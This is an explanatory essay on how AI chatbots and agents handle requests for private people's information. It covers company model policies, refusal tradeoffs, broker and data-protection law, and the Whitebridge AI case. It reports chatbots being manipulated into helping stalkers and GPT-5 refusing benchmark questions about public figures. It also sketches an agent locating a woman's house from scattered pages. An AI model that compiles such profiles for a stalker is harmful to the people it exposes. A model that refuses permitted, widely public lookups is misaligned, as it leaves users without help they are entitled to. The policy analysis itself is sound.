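### What the companies tell their models

A company cannot review every conversation, so most of the protection has to come from the model. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. Under the first draft, from May 2024, the model should not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information was available somewhere online. For public figures, the model could share information that was generally public and unlikely to cause harm, such as an official's office phone number, but should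 withhold the official's personal number.

The rule in the 2024 draft was stricter than most privacy law. California's Delete Act lets a broker keep any information that comes from a government record, but the draft's test was whether an answer would intrude on someone, regardless of where the information came from. In this respect the rule resembled Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, and it left the model to judge what is private in each setting.

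Later versions of the Spec kept privacy among the firmer limits. OpenAI revised it in February 2025 to encourage open discussion of controversial subjects, but listed violating personal privacy alongside building a bomb as things the model should never give detailed instructions for. The following autumn's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), included preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals, and those others include people whom users look up. ChatGPT's answer to Sherman's second question is hard to place under these rules because it explained where addresses can be found, but only at a level of detail that most people would call general knowledge.

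On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. Faithfulness to human intent comes first, followed by minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a guide for situations that instructions do not cover. The model mainly serves the intent of OpenAI, developers and users. However, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that care includes attention to everyone an action affects. A model should therefore also consider the person a user is searching for.

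Neither users nor developers can override the Spec's top-level, or "root", rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the new explanation of what root rules are for puts more stress on the risk of "exposing private personal information" and less on preventing physical harm. He considers this a mistake, though he thinks most of the important rules survive. For home addresses, both concerns favor withholding the information, because the main reason to withhold an address is that someone might go there to do harm.

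Two other changes affect agents. Mowshowitz notes a new rule that the model should not bypass a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. An agent barred from looking up an address should therefore not send a second agent to do it. The Spec also has a new section on how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to judge what someone wants. If a user has complained for weeks about a former partner who blocked him, that history could change how the model interprets a request for her address.

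OpenAI's Model Spec states an aim that the company's products may not meet. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that its live models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. As Mowshowitz observes, it relies more on character and less on rules than the Spec does. It lists individual privacy, freedom from undue surveillance and people's right to information among the many values Claude should weigh. Claude should also consider how likely harm is, how bad it would be and how much its help adds to what is freely available. This approach can adapt to unforeseen cases, but outsiders find it harder to say in advance what Claude should do when someone asks about Anna.

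### Tests in system cards

A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that its developer publishes at release. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, in March 2023, already warned that people might combine the model with outside data to identify individuals. In one example, the model linked a Rutgers University email address to a phone number with a New Jersey area code and explained its reasoning.

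In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web for many minutes and writes a report. The tool's system card describes the aggregation problem almost as Solove does. OpenAI had already trained its models to refuse requests for a private person's home address. For deep research it updated its rules on personal data, wrote new tests and added a blocklist to the system around the model.

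Tests like these usually measure how often a model's answers comply with the company's own policy, on prompts the company chose. They can show whether a new model breaks that policy more often than the last one, but not whether the policy allows the right disclosures. A model that scores well on single requests may still break the policy during a long search in which each step looks harmless.

The Grok card in use in December 2025 contained less about privacy. In it, xAI promised filters to reject "classes of harmful requests", but Dupré found that these classes did not specifically include stalking or requests for personal information.

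### Telling a stalker from an old friend

A process server needs a current home address to deliver court papers. A reporter may need one to check whether a mayor lives in the town, and an old friend may want to send a letter. A stalker can claim to be any of them. Look-up services could demand a licence number or visit a customer's office, although ChoicePoint vetted its customers badly. A chatbot generally has only the user's claims and earlier messages to judge by.

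Novak told Claude that he had once had the number and had forgotten it, but Claude refused to provide it. A stalker could tell the same story as an honest person who had lost a phone. Every chatbot that turned Novak down was withholding his own number from him, but had no reliable way of knowing it was his. However, in October 2026 Mehrotra (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* that misleading prompts could lead chatbots to help stalkers spy on their victims.

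Since a model can seldom identify the sender, Anthropic's constitution suggests that it picture everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the answer that is best for the whole group. A little arithmetic shows what this involves. Let s be the share of askers who are dangerous, H the average harm of helping one of them, and B the average benefit of helping an honest one. Helping does more good than harm only if:

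(1 − s) × B > s × H

If one asker in 1,000 is dangerous, the chatbot should refuse whenever the harm a dangerous asker could do is more than 999 times the benefit to an honest one. A private person's home address plausibly meets that threshold, because an honest asker may save an hour while a dangerous one may kill somebody. The harm from sharing an office phone number is much smaller, so the chatbot should answer the same group of askers.

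If an address is already on the web, a chatbot does less harm by giving it to a stalker but also less good by giving it to an old friend, since either could find it without help. The common argument that the address is on the web anyway therefore favours answering only if dangerous people are more likely than honest ones to keep looking after a refusal. Some dangerous people do keep looking, as Liam Youens did when he bought one search after another until he knew where Amy Boyer worked. Others may act on an impulse that passes, and nobody has measured how many askers belong to either group.

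A chatbot can avoid part of the dilemma by helping users contact a person instead of locating them. It can find a work email address, as Gemini did for Novak, or draft a message asking the person for their details, as ChatGPT offered to do for Sherman. This is enough for most people trying to reach an old friend, and it lets the person being sought decide whether to reply. But in many cases a process server cannot deliver papers by email, and a woman who has fled a violent husband may need to find out, without alerting him, whether he has moved nearby.

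### The cost of refusing too much

Strict refusals also harm people, though less visibly than doxxing a celebrity does. *TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) encountered this problem while testing agents that answer questions about pictures using web search. Some questions were about who was in a photograph or where a researcher worked. GPT-5 declined to answer them even when the person was a public figure and the fact was widely available online, and the scoring counted each refusal as a mistake.

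On a set of questions called FVQA, search and image tools raised the score of Qwen3-VL-32B, a downloadable Chinese model, from 33 to 63 percent. GPT-5 scored 55 percent both with and without the tools. On another set, MMSearch, GPT-5 scored 56 percent with the tools, compared with Qwen's 63. Sun and colleagues attribute results like these to the refusals, but they do not report how many there were, so part of the gap may have other causes. GPT-5 still had the higher average across ten sets other than FVQA, including MMSearch. They tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and newer models may behave differently.

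Identifying a stranger from a photograph is also riskier than answering a question about a named politician, because it could let a man learn the name of a woman he saw on a train. A company that wants to prevent this has some reason to refuse all questions about faces. A user who asks about a well-known senator's portrait then gets the same refusal.

Refusing questions about public figures also makes it harder to vet officials and candidates, a use of public records that few people oppose. If an agent treats a candidate's conviction for tax fraud as private, the candidate benefits at voters' expense. Refusals can also hurt people who want to know what strangers can find out about them. An agent that refuses to profile someone for a stalker may also refuse when that person asks for their own profile, which they could use to find the sources and request removals.

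The 2024 Spec's distinction between an official's office and home deals with many of these cases. Under it, a model gives the voter the candidate's public record but not the street address. The distinction works less well when where an official lives is itself the news, as it was for the New Brunswick journalist Charles Kratovil. A model following the New Jersey court's compromise could name the town and withhold the house number, but it would have to recognise that the reporter needed only the town.

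## 2026: Which broker protections apply to AI agents

A chatbot that withholds a house number is following its maker's rules, which the maker can change. Data brokers' duties come from statutes and court rulings, but legislators wrote the statutes for businesses that work differently from chatbots.

| | Data broker | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data sit | In the broker's own files | Mostly on other people's websites, with a little in the model's parameters |
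| Who joins the records | The broker, in advance, for nearly everyone | The model, on request, for one person |
| Whether a file persists | Yes, often for years | Usually only in the user's chat history or wherever the user saves it |
| Who pays | The customer | The user or an employer, and nobody for a free version |
| Who can correct an error | The broker, until a supplier sends the error again | A website can fix its page and a provider can block a statement, but the next search may repeat the mistake |
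| What trail remains | Customer accounts and payments, and sometimes a log of searches | The provider's logs, or only traces on the user's computer and the sites it visited |

How far a broker protection applies to AI agents depends on whom it binds, what triggers it (for example, a sale, a stored file or a purpose) and whether it exempts public information. Most of the conclusions below are based on the wording of the laws, because courts have decided very little about AI agents that profile people.

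| Protection | Whom it binds | Trigger | Exempts public information? | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-reporting duties | Companies that regularly assemble reports on people for others | Purpose | No | Partly |
| Registration and deletion | Companies that collect and sell data on people they have no direct relationship with | Sale | Yes | Partly for sellers of AI-written reports, hardly at all for chatbots |
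| Address-withholding laws | In New Jersey, anyone who receives a notice | Disclosure after the notice | No | Largely, if a company runs the agent |
| Closed and redacted records | Mainly the office that holds them | Release | No | Fully, apart from older copies |
| robots.txt | Nobody, by itself | An automated visit | No | Only as a request |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | Whoever discloses information carelessly | Foreseeable risk of a crime | No | Partly |
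| Provider refusals | The provider's own products | The user's request | Depends on the policy | Fully on those products, not on models people run themselves |
| European data protection law | Whoever decides why and how to use the data, except for household purposes | Any processing | No | Largely on paper |

### Credit-reporting duties

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to a company that sells reports for hiring decisions, whether a person or a language model writes them. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, advises data sellers to consider how buyers are likely to use the data. It also notes that the Federal Trade Commission treats reports on prospective tenants as covered by the Act.

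It is harder to tell whether the Act applies to general-purpose agents. Suppose a hospital manager asks a chatbot to look into Anna Bell, the fictional nurse, before a job interview. The chatbot assembles information that the manager will use to decide whether to hire Bell. But the Act covers companies that assemble information to furnish consumer reports to others, and the chatbot's provider can argue that it sells a general tool, which the manager used to do her own research.

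A federal appeals court accepted a similar defence in *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019). Lenders had used software from Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, to evaluate borrowers, and the court held that the lenders, not Fannie Mae, did the evaluating. This reasoning fits an agent less well, because the agent chooses the sources and decides which Anna Bell they describe. If courts accept the defence anyway, neither the manager nor the provider would be a consumer reporting agency. Anna could then lose the job over another Anna Bell's bankruptcy, and the Act would not give her any right to be told about the report or to dispute it.

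A lawsuit against Eightfold AI may settle part of this question. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the company's software predicts whether applicants will suit a job and gives them labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their applications. The plaintiffs want the court to treat the resulting score as a consumer report. The law firm ZwillGen calls this attempt more direct than earlier challenges to hiring software.

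The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold also drew on LinkedIn, GitHub and other public databases, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026). Eightfold said in its April 2026 motion to dismiss that its software analyses what applicants provide, for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). An agent that searches the web is much closer to the plaintiffs' description of Eightfold's software. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

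An AI provider that says it is not a consumer reporting agency also can't claim two benefits that agencies receive. The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Regulate Data Brokers* (2026) notes that the Act gives agencies partial immunity from suits for defamation and invasion of privacy, and that many state privacy laws exempt companies the Act covers.

States could also go further than Congress. About half have their own credit-reporting laws, and Vermont's definition of a consumer report has no purpose requirement. An agent's report for a curious neighbour might therefore count as one in Vermont, if the provider met the rest of the definition.

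### Registration and deletion

Bloomberg Government's *Data Broker Rules from Regulators May Catch Businesses Off Guard* explains that California defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship. The definition does not mention keeping a database, so a company that researches a named person on demand and sells the report could be a broker even if it deletes the report the next day.

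The case against an ordinary chatbot is weaker but not hopeless. Under California's privacy law, "collecting" includes accessing information, and "selling" includes making it available for money. A subscription chatbot that finds Anna's phone number arguably does both. Its provider would answer that customers pay for a model, not for data about Anna, and that the company does not knowingly collect anything about her. No court seems to have decided this. Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, describes the new broker laws as frameworks that exist solely to regulate the data broker industry, which suggests they are far removed from general-purpose AI.

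Even if the Delete Act did apply, a provider might have little to delete beyond some chat logs and a few facts in a model's parameters. Since 2025, California law has recognised that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it, but removing one phone number from a trained model is difficult.

The Act's ban on selling new data about someone who has asked for deletion would be more useful. An AI report seller would have to check each order against the state's list of requests, so the list would work as a partial "do not profile" register. The seller could still report anything from public records.

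People also need to know whom to ask. Greisz (2025) calls the distance between people and brokers they have never heard of the "interaction gap", which state registries are meant to reduce. AI agents widen this gap because no company holds Anna's profile until somebody requests it, and she cannot find out which product then wrote it.

Deletion laws affect agents indirectly, since an agent can't read a page that a people-search site has taken down. But Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI*, a summary of the audit by Gueorguieva and colleagues, reports that most brokers ignore disclosure rules.

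### Anna Bell after a deletion request

Suppose Anna lives in California and files a request through DROP, the state's deletion platform, and every registered broker complies. The brokers delete her phone number and other commercial data about her, but a people-search site can keep the deed to 14 Alder Lane. DROP may then show "Deleted" beside a broker that still publishes her address.

Suppose a woman has asked data brokers to delete her records, and a man with a grudge asks an AI agent to find her. The agent uses the street name in her running club's newsletter to find her deed on the county's website, which gives her house number. It doesn't need to open a broker's page. Her deletion request has kept only her phone number and some guesses about her shopping from him.

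He would do worse if the county kept its deeds offline. The agent would then need a people-search site that had copied the deed, and the exemption lets the site show it.

Anna's most effective step may be to ask the running club to edit its newsletter. Neither the Delete Act nor any other law in this example gives her the right to demand this, but the club has little reason to refuse. Without the references to her job, accident and street, an agent would struggle to connect the nurse with the homeowner, unless a web archive had kept the original.

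### Orders to withhold an address

New Jersey's Daniel's Law carries over to AI agents better than the deletion laws do, because it covers addresses taken from deeds and binds anyone who receives a protected person's notice, even if the recipient keeps no file. An AI provider could plausibly receive a valid notice, but no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's private answer to one user counts as disclosure under the law.

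Compliance would be difficult. A broker can suppress one entry in its database, but an agent may find the address on any of dozens of pages and write it in many ways. The provider would need a filter that checked answers against a list of protected people and their addresses, and that list would be dangerous if it leaked. The filter would also have to distinguish a police officer called Michael Smith from everyone else with that name. Under the New Jersey Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, trying to comply would not excuse a mistake.

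A cautious provider might find it cheaper to withhold all private home addresses. That would give Anna the protection the legislature reserved for officials and their families, but make chatbots less useful to tenants and process servers.

None of this would help a judge much against a man who runs an agent on his own computer, because she cannot send him a notice if she doesn't know he is looking for her.

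### Limits at the source

Restrictions on the original record work against AI agents as well as people. An agent cannot open a driving record that the motor vehicle department refuses to release, or a court file that a judge has sealed. The driver-records law also forbids people to obtain driving records for an improper purpose, so it applies to a user who tricks an official into sending one. The main weakness is that closing a record does not remove copies that brokers and web archives have already made.

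An office can also make a record harder to reach without closing it. Federal courts do this for Social Security and immigration cases. Anyone can read the full electronic file at the courthouse, but people not involved in the case can generally see only the list of filings and the court's decisions online. This deliberately restores some of the practical obscurity that computers removed, because an AI agent searching online cannot read the full file, though a reporter who goes to the courthouse still can.

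Other access controls work better against brokers than against agents. A daily download limit or a small fee per document makes copying a whole register slow or expensive. But someone looking for Anna needs only one deed, and an agent that can operate a browser may be able to fill in the county's search form as a person would. To stop such a search, the office would have to check who is asking and why, which conflicts with the idea of a public record.

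In Germany, people generally need a legitimate interest to inspect the land register. Sweden has the opposite tradition, and its tax authority sells data about residents to brokers, which publish it. *Annual Report 2025* (2026) by noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, reports that Sweden's Supreme Court ruled that authorities must treat data as confidential when the recipient is likely to use it in breach of European data protection law. The tax authority still rejected one man's request to stop selling his data, and noyb has appealed on his behalf.

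The weakest limit is a website's robots.txt file, which automated visitors can ignore. Companies wrote their robots.txt policies for crawlers, and some apply different rules when a user requests a page. Perplexity, for example, has told website owners that its agent generally ignores robots.txt for such requests. A login requirement has more legal force in the United States. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that copying web pages open to everyone probably does not break the main federal law against computer hacking, but it distinguished these from pages that require permission to enter.

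### Liability for foreseeable harm

In the Amy Boyer case, New Hampshire's highest court set out a duty of care that arises from the risk of a crime, so it does not depend on a stored file. A court could extend this duty to an AI provider, but none appears to have done so.

A provider might know more than Docusearch did. The broker saw a name, a payment and a series of orders, while a chatbot with memory may have weeks of the user's messages. But a provider handles far more requests than a small broker, and most users reveal nothing alarming. A court would have to decide what reasonable care means at that scale, and whether a violent customer's own decision breaks the causal link between the answer and the harm.

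Providers might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. That defence is stronger for a list of links than for text a model wrote. In *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), a federal appeals court let a credit-reporting suit proceed against a company that had rewritten and summarised court records, which is similar to what an agent does when it summarises Anna's lawsuit.

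Liability comes after the injury, and the plaintiff has to prove where the attacker got the address. The court in Boyer's case could list each piece of information Liam Youens bought because Docusearch had sold it to him. An AI provider's logs could also show where an attacker got an address, if the provider still has them.

### Refusals, and models that no provider supervises

Refusals by AI models are the nearest thing to the customer checks that brokers promised in the 1990s. They are voluntary, but a company that makes false promises about them could face action from the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving consumers.

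A refusal policy cannot cover an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run it. A user can retrain the model to stop refusing, and no company is reading the conversation or able to close the account. The developer also can't undo the release. noyb observes that Meta can hardly recall or update a Llama model once others have downloaded it. Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig treat this kind of loss of control over personal data as a legal problem separate from the use of public data in training.

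To find most private people, an open-weight agent still has to use a search service and open pages on other people's sites. The companies that run them could refuse suspicious traffic or keep logs, but they see only fragments of the search, and a query about Alder Lane looks like a house buyer's. Limits at the source therefore matter most here, along with laws against stalking and harassment, which bind users whatever software they use.

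Not every private search should be treated as suspicious. For example, Anna could use an open-weight model to see what a stranger might learn about her without sending her medical history to an AI company. Open-weight models are only some months behind the best commercial ones, so a protection that depends entirely on commercial providers will miss capable agents.

### European data protection law

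The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers more than American broker laws. It regulates any "processing" of personal data, which includes reading, combining and disclosing it, and it has no general exemption for public information. It places most duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied this to search engines in *Google Spain* (2014), holding that Google was a controller for the personal data in its results even though others had written the pages. The court reasoned that searching for a name gives anyone a structured overview of a person, connecting facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect. An agent's profile fits that description better than a list of links does, but the court does not appear to have ruled on agents. When a business uses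 a provider's model, the provider may also argue that it only processes data on the business's behalf, which would leave the business with most of the duties.

**Lawful basis.** A controller needs one of six legal grounds. Anna has not consented to a stranger's search and has no contract with the provider, so the provider would probably rely on "legitimate interests". This ground requires that the interest be real and lawful, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the person's rights not outweigh it. A process server could meet these conditions more easily than a man with a grudge, but the provider often cannot tell which of them is searching.

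Sensitive data, such as health and political opinions, need a further justification. One is that the person has "manifestly made public" the data. This fits Anna's case poorly, because she had to tell the court about her treatment for anxiety to claim damages. In 2019 the Court of Justice relaxed the rule for search engines, which have to deal with sensitive results only after the person complains. AI providers might ask for the same concession.

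**Notice.** A controller that gets someone's data from a source other than that person must normally notify them within a month, or when it first discloses the data to someone else, if sooner. Poland's regulator enforced this in 2019 against Bisnode, a business-data company that had copied millions of people's details from public registers and notified only those whose email addresses it had.

If the rule were applied strictly to an agent, the provider would have to tell Anna about a search as soon as the answer appeared, a warning that no American broker had to give. But the same rule could alert a violent husband that the wife who left him was checking where he lived. Providers can claim an exception when notice would take disproportionate effort, and the limits of that exception are likely to matter a great deal for agents.

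**Accuracy.** Personal data must be accurate, and people can have errors corrected. When the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him in March 2025, which went to the Irish Data Protection Commission and was still pending when noyb published its annual report. In a 2024 case about a public figure's birth date, OpenAI said it could not correct the information and could only block it for certain prompts.

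Blocking might be enough to fix one false sentence, but it works less well for a profile. If an agent has confused one nurse with another, the provider can block the false statement that she went bankrupt, but the next answer could still give the other nurse's address as hers.

**Erasure.** People can ask a controller to erase their data, or object to its use, when the legal conditions are met. The right to erasure has exceptions for free expression and public duties. In a 2017 case about an Italian company register, the Court of Justice held that people generally could not demand the removal of their details, because others needed them to do business safely. A similar argument could apply to a deed register.

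Search engines must sometimes remove a page from the results for a person's name, although the page itself stays online. This partly protects people from agents that use those engines. But the removal applies only to searches for the name, so an agent that has learned Anna's street from another source may still find the page by searching for the street.

**Household use.** The GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activity. Someone who asks an agent about an old friend is probably exempt, while an employer or landlord who checks an applicant is not. The Court of Justice interprets the exemption narrowly, and held in 2014 that it did not cover a man's home security camera because the camera also filmed the street. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a private individual's secret profile of a neighbour.

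The exemption does not cover companies that supply the means for household processing, so a chatbot provider may have duties even when its user has none. If the user runs an open-weight model on a home computer, there may be no such company. Anna can then rely only on claims against the websites that published the facts and on whatever criminal law applies to the man.

Regulators are still working out how these rules apply to AI. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the regulator's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, including its work on legal basis, transparency and the right to object. The rules may also become looser. In 2026 Ireland's presidency of the EU Council circulated a proposal that has leaked but is not law. In *AI* (2026), noyb, which opposes the proposal, says it would put AI companies' interest in profit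 above people's fundamental rights.

### Whitebridge AI

Whitebridge AI, a Lithuanian company, sells AI-written reports on named individuals to anyone, as a people-search site does, but says it gathers the material only when asked, as an agent does. Its chief executive told the Lithuanian public broadcaster in LRT's *Who's buying your digital past?* (2025) that the company does not "proactively collect or store personal data" and erases reports after 30 days.

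In August 2025, Whitebridge.ai's website claimed that 2.6 million people had been searched for, 560,000 reports had been generated and almost 80,000 users had registered. The reports draw on social media, news and other sources, and include AI-generated personality traits and advice on how to talk to the person described. noyb's *Whitebridge.ai* (2025) describes advertisements that encouraged people to check their own data, and argues that the company frightens people into buying information that the law entitles them to see for free.

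Two people found that Whitebridge offered reports on them and asked the company for their data. When they received none, noyb bought the reports, which contained false warnings for "sexual nudity" and "dangerous political content". The two then asked for corrections, but Whitebridge demanded a qualified electronic signature, a form of digital identification that neither had, saying that AI makes identity documents easy to forge. Anyone could buy the same reports without proving their identity.

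In September 2025, noyb (2025) filed a complaint against Whitebridge with Lithuania's data protection authority. It accused the company of processing personal data without a lawful basis, failing to notify people, ignoring requests for access and correction, and producing inaccurate data. It asked the authority to ban the unlawful processing and suggested a fine. A ban would do more than erasure because Whitebridge already deletes its reports and can write new ones whenever somebody pays.

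Whitebridge's main defence was that it used only public sources and had the freedom to conduct business. noyb's reply is convincing, because neither is among the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data. But noyb goes further than the case law when it claims that a purely commercial aim cannot be a legitimate interest. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that a commercial interest can qualify if it is lawful. noyb argues more convincingly that the reports were unnecessary and that people could not reasonably expect them.

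The dispute over social media is similar. noyb treats posts as private even when users have not restricted them, and cites the sites' robots.txt files as evidence that the posts were never fully public. But under the 2023 judgment it relies on, people can make posts public through their settings. noyb's argument is much stronger for one complainant, whose Instagram account Whitebridge listed as a source even though it was open only to followers he had accepted.

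The company also claimed that it could not notify the people in its reports because it had no direct contact details for them. noyb answered that the reports identified these people's social media accounts and contact details. It cited the British regulator's view that a broker cannot avoid notifying people just because it holds data on so many, since that would reward companies for collecting more. An on-demand service has even less excuse, because it could send one message for each report.

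The Lithuanian authority closed noyb's complaint without ruling on these arguments, according to noyb's annual report. It had decided that the problem could affect many people and opened its own investigation and cross-border proceedings, and national law does not let it examine a complaint that overlaps with an inspection. It promised to report the result, but no decision appears to have followed yet.

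American law might also apply to Whitebridge. noyb notes that the company promotes its reports for hiring decisions, the same kind of marketing that led to legal action against Spokeo in 2012. If Whitebridge sells reports on American applicants for that purpose, it would struggle to argue that it is only a search tool.

A favourable decision would still need enforcement. French, Greek, Italian and Dutch regulators have fined Clearview AI roughly €100 million in total. Clearview is an American company that identifies faces from billions of online photographs. noyb, which says the company has ignored the fines, has filed a criminal complaint in Austria against it and its managers. Enforcement against Whitebridge should be easier because it is based in Vilnius, in the EU.

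### Did search engines already do this?

A sceptic can reasonably say that an agent reads only pages that a patient person could find with a search engine, so if every fact about Anna is already online, the agent has only saved the man an evening of searching. The objection is strong when one people-search page contains the whole profile, or when the searcher is a determined stalker who would spend the evening anyway.

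It is weaker when the facts are scattered. In the profiling tests, doctoral students opened about as many pages as the agents but recorded far fewer facts. The man would not have learned from a search engine that the accident in the newsletter was the one in the lawsuit. Effort probably also deters people who are only curious or briefly angry.

Search engines also have their own privacy duties and policies. *Google Spain* gave Europeans a way to remove some results for their names. Since 2022 Google has also let people elsewhere ask it to remove results that show their home address or phone number. If agents are only better search engines, their providers have little reason to offer less protection. A removal tool for agents would be harder to build because it would need to cover addresses that a model works out from several pages.

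The comparison does show that rules aimed only at agents could be arbitrary. A law that stopped a chatbot from giving out Anna's address but left it as the first result of an ordinary search would do little to protect her.

### Speech and open records

New limits in the United States must also comply with the First Amendment. *You Have the Right to Be Deleted* (Cinnamon, 2025) examines the challenges that brokers could bring against deletion laws. An AI agent provider could make the brokers' argument that facts from public records are speech, and add that users have a right to receive information.

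It is uncertain whether courts will treat an agent's answer as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was protected. That case concerned conversations with a fictional character, whereas a factual answer about who owns a house looks more like the information the Supreme Court has protected. A reporter's interest in receiving that answer would be even stronger.

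Some protections mostly avoid this difficulty. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a company can have its own model refuse requests. Limits on what a government office releases are also less open to challenge. A rule against using a secret report to reject a job applicant regulates the hiring decision, and everyone can still discuss the records behind the report.

However, restricting public records at the source also hinders legitimate uses. If a court makes its files available only at a terminal in the building, they become harder to reach for a small newspaper as well as for a stalker. Large brokers can pay someone to visit, so such a rule could even strengthen them. Removing names from deeds would make it harder to identify a slum landlord or find an official's undeclared property.

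The best answer to the open-records objection is to base each limit on why the records are open. A buyer needs the complete history of one house, so a register can let anyone search by address but require people to identify themselves before searching by owner's name. A journalist could still identify herself and look up a mayor's properties, and the log would discourage misuse. This would not protect Anna completely, because the newsletter already names her street, and an agent could check the houses on Alder Lane one at a time until it found her.
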